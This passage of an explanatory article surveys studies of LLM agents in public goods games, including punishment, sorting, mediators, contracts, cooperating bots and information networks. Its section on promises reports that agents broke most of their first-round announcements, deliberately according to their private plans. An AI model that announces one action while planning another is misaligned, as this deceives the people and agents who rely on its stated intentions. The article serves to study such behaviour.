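| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns of play, the first of which is that all four ordinary models became more cooperative over time. Agents using o1-mini gave less and less until contributions collapsed. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept giving about the same amount whatever happened. Both o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperating and defecting.

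The reasoning models free-rode more as a group, but reasoning may not be the cause. If it were, we would expect o3-mini to contribute less at higher reasoning effort, but it contributed more. High-effort o3-mini and o1-preview had only one run each, so their results are especially uncertain.

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, the reverse of what people did. Rewards are an expensive way to deter free-riders because each one only moves a token from one agent to another. With all seven agents in one group, an agent gains about 15 tokens by keeping 20 instead of contributing them. The other six can cancel that gain with a little over 5 tokens of punishment, but they would need to spend 15 on rewards for contributing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence at all. Results from the cooperative groups can't settle this, because those groups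 had almost nobody to punish. Adding a scripted free-rider would test it better.

Among newer models, ordinary ones no longer look reliably more cooperative than reasoning ones. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in games played once. These models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Only the much older GPT-4o often cooperated, and even it free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game. But the prompt told agents to maximise their own points, and they could not sanction each other, so the experiment doesn't show how newer models would use punishment. All of these models are also well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

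### Keeping free-riders away

Grouping cooperators together protects them without changing the free-riders. In *Disposition, History and Contributions in Public Goods Experiments*, Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe (2007) grouped players by how much they contributed, so that high contributors played with each other. The players were not told this, so cooperators could learn only from experience that their partners also contributed. Cooperators kept up their contributions much better than they did in random groups.

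Suppose 28 of 40 players match the others' contributions exactly and 12 are free-riders, roughly the share of free-riders in the Zurich experiment. In random groups of four, only about a third of the matchers have no free-rider among their partners. Sorting the players by type produces seven groups of matchers, who can earn 32 tokens each, and three groups of free-riders, who earn 20 each.

If players know the rule, sorting gives selfish ones a reason to contribute too. Suppose each player's group depends on their contribution in the previous round. A player who free-rides among contributors earns 44 tokens but is grouped with free-riders in the next round. To rejoin the contributors, the player must contribute in that round, which earns only 8 tokens. Alternating this way earns an average of 26 tokens a round, compared with 32 for contributing every time.

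Even without free-riders, cooperation declines when people match each other's contributions imperfectly, and sorting doesn't stop this. Sorting also requires someone who can see individual contributions and assign people to groups.

The agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* could sort themselves by choosing a group, but all seven used the same model, so they had few lasting differences to sort by. A more informative experiment would mix models and compare random groups with groups based on past contributions.

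### Repetition, reputation and binding agreements

In the Madrid experiment, repetition restored cooperation only in pairs. In larger groups, players may need an arrangement that depends less on everyone's patience. Tewolde and colleagues compared several such arrangements using the same language models:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with probability 0.8 and see the last three rounds.
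- **Reputation:** players get new partners every round and see what those partners did before. In a fuller version, they also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them, under a rule that everyone knows in advance.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, the agents proposed the rules themselves and voted on them. They played a public goods game with three players and three games with two players, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the table, 0% means that players earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% what they would if everyone cooperated.

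| Arrangement | Gain achieved, all models equally common | Gain achieved after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partners' own actions only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support full cooperation among selfish players. For repetition and reputation, this requires that another round is likely enough. But everyone defecting is also an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, so players still have to expect the others to choose the cooperative one. The agents seem to have found this hardest to expect when partners kept changing, as they did under reputation, where uncertainty about the others appeared in 58% of the agents'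 explanations.

The public goods game shows why the formal arrangements did better. Each of the three players starts with 1 point and has m = 0.5, so each earns 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. Suppose a mediator contributes for all three if they all delegate to it, and for nobody otherwise. If the other two delegate, a player earns 1.5 by delegating and 1 by free-riding. If either of them doesn't, the player keeps their point whether they delegate or free-ride.

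This works like strict threshold tit-for-tat without the losing first round. A player who delegates doesn't risk contributing alone, so it can delegate even if it doesn't trust the others at all. But a single player who refuses still ends cooperation for everybody.

A contract can remove even that weakness once it is in force. Free-riding gains a player 0.5 points, so if every free-rider must give up 0.6 points, split between the other two players, contributing is best whatever those two do. In the public goods game, 94% of the agents' contract proposals made contributing at least as good as free-riding in every case. The agents' mediators were less reliable. Delegating was an equilibrium under 80–89% of proposals in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and the rate was roughly 22% lower in the public goods game.

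Without such agreements, the agents were poor conditional cooperators. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often free-rode in the first round even when they would probably meet the same partners again. When partners changed every round, every model except Gemini free-rode in the first round at least half the time. In the reputation condition, the models defected 80–100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

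The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which users switched to models that earned more. This selection helped cooperation, whereas in the simulations of Willis and colleagues, selection nearly eliminated cooperation from public goods groups of 64. The results are compatible because Tewolde and colleagues used groups of two or three and changed the rules so that cooperating could benefit a player. Without those changes, selection made their groups less cooperative too.

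### Adding players who always contribute

People can also come to expect more cooperation without new rules. People contributed more when Bechtel and Scheve led them to expect more cooperation from others. A few players who always contribute might have a similar effect.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tried this in groups of ten that included zero, one or two bots that always contributed everything they had. The other agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all older models by late 2026. The marginal return was 0.3, and agents carried their earnings from one round to the next. Without bots, agents began by contributing around 55% of their wealth, and in the baseline condition this share fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One bot almost stopped the decline, and with two the share rose by about 1 point a round.

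Ordinary matching can produce this pattern. Suppose agents start at 50% and each contributes 0.9 times the average share that the other nine contributed. Without bots, the agents' next contribution is 45%. One bot raises the average that each agent responds to, so the agents stay at 50%. With two bots, they rise to 55%. The bots have the opposite effect to a free-rider, even if nobody knows they are bots.

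Hu and colleagues had agents predict the others' contributions before each decision. With two bots in the group, agents underestimated the others more than they did without bots. They also gave about 4 percentage points less relative to their own predictions. Hu and colleagues interpret this as strategic free-riding that the bots made safe. It could equally be imperfect matching. An agent that always gives 80% of what it expects from others will give 8 points less than it expects when it expects 40%, and 12 points less when it expects 60%, without having become more selfish.

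The effect generally did not last. After ten rounds, each agent played a single round with nine strangers and no bots, and past experience with bots made no significant difference to how much it gave. The exception was GPT-4.1, which gave more if it had previously played with two bots in a group where everyone could see individual contributions. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied without adopting a norm. But a conditional cooperator would fail this test too, because it has no reason to expect strangers to behave like its old group. An operator who relies on such bots would have to keep them in the group and accept that they earn less than the agents around them.

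### Showing agents what others did

Seeing whether others contribute can either reassure or discourage a conditional cooperator. In human experiments, contributions generally fell faster when players could see what their group-mates earned.

Hu and colleagues' agents reduced their contributions much more slowly when they saw what each member contributed instead of only the average. In the baseline, showing individual contributions slowed the decline by about as much as adding one bot.

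*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) found the opposite. Ten copies of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, a small and old model, played 20 rounds. Every agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the previous round. The researchers added between 0 and 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past actions but not its earnings. In the public goods game, the group earned most with no links, because agents who saw low contributions copied them.

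More information helped, or did no harm, in games where the players' interests were mostly aligned. It did harm overall in the public goods game, in a version of that game where contributions were worthless unless they reached a threshold, and in a game about avoiding a crowded bar. In the threshold game, welfare was 23% lower with every link than with none. It did not fall steadily as links were added, probably because the links helped agents both to coordinate and to copy free-riders.

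Who saw whom also mattered. Ilami and Heydari compared four arrangements of 40 links, and the worst was two tight clusters with a weak connection between them. In the three games where information did harm, welfare was 13–33% lower under this arrangement than under the best one. They suggest that low contributions became entrenched in each cluster because there was too little outside contact to correct them. If so, clusters that started out cooperative would protect cooperation, but the experiment did not test this.

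The two studies used different models and different games, so it isn't clear why visibility helped in one and hurt in the other. If agents copy what they see, the starting level of contributions may determine whether visibility helps or hurts. An operator could test this by showing agents the same scripted partners contributing a lot in some runs and little in others. Hiding individual contributions also prevents agents from punishing or excluding free-riders.

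### The limits of promises

Players could also promise each other that they will contribute. This looks like an easy way for fair-minded players to coordinate, but a player who plans to keep its tokens has the same reason to promise, because it also wants the others to contribute.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents kept such promises. Groups of five copies of a model played ten rounds of several games. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own payout. In each round, the agents wrote private plans, took turns announcing an action, and then chose what to do. They then saw everyone's announcements and actions and rated how much they trusted each player.

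In the public goods game, each agent had 5 tokens and m was 0.3. The contributions below are calculated from the average payoffs. An announcement counts as broken if the agent contributed a different amount.

| | Broken announcements, round 1 | Broken announcements, round 10 | Average contribution, round 1 | Average contribution, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
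| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 90% | 2.0 | 0.4 |

GPT-5.2's agents became honest but not cooperative. By the end, they mostly announced that they would contribute almost nothing, and did as they said. Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round. In the second, they contributed nothing and mostly announced that they would, and their contributions rose only after that. Llama's agents kept breaking their announcements throughout. Reliable announcements may have allowed Claude's agents to build up cooperation, but GPT-5.2's announcements also became reliable and its agents never built up cooperation.

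Most of the broken announcements in the public goods game appear to have been deliberate. For all three models, more than 90% of them matched a private written plan to announce one amount and contribute another. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the action.

Mixing models added another problem. In a game where diners split a restaurant bill, Llama's agents tended to order cheaply when the others announced that they would, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as non-binding. A single Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 points a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, who earned 2.37 each. The differences were much smaller in the public goods game, at most 0.45 tokens a round. Still, an agent that has learned to trust announcements from copies of itself may be wrong to trust the same announcements from another model.

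A deposit could make promises more reliable. In this public goods game, an agent gains 0.7 tokens for each token it keeps instead of contributing. If it forfeits more than that from its deposit for each promised token it withholds, it does best by honoring its promise. A selfish agent would then refuse to promise anything, unless the promise became binding only once all five agents had signed. In that case, an agent that signs ends up with 7.5 tokens, as do the others, if they all sign, and loses nothing if they don't.
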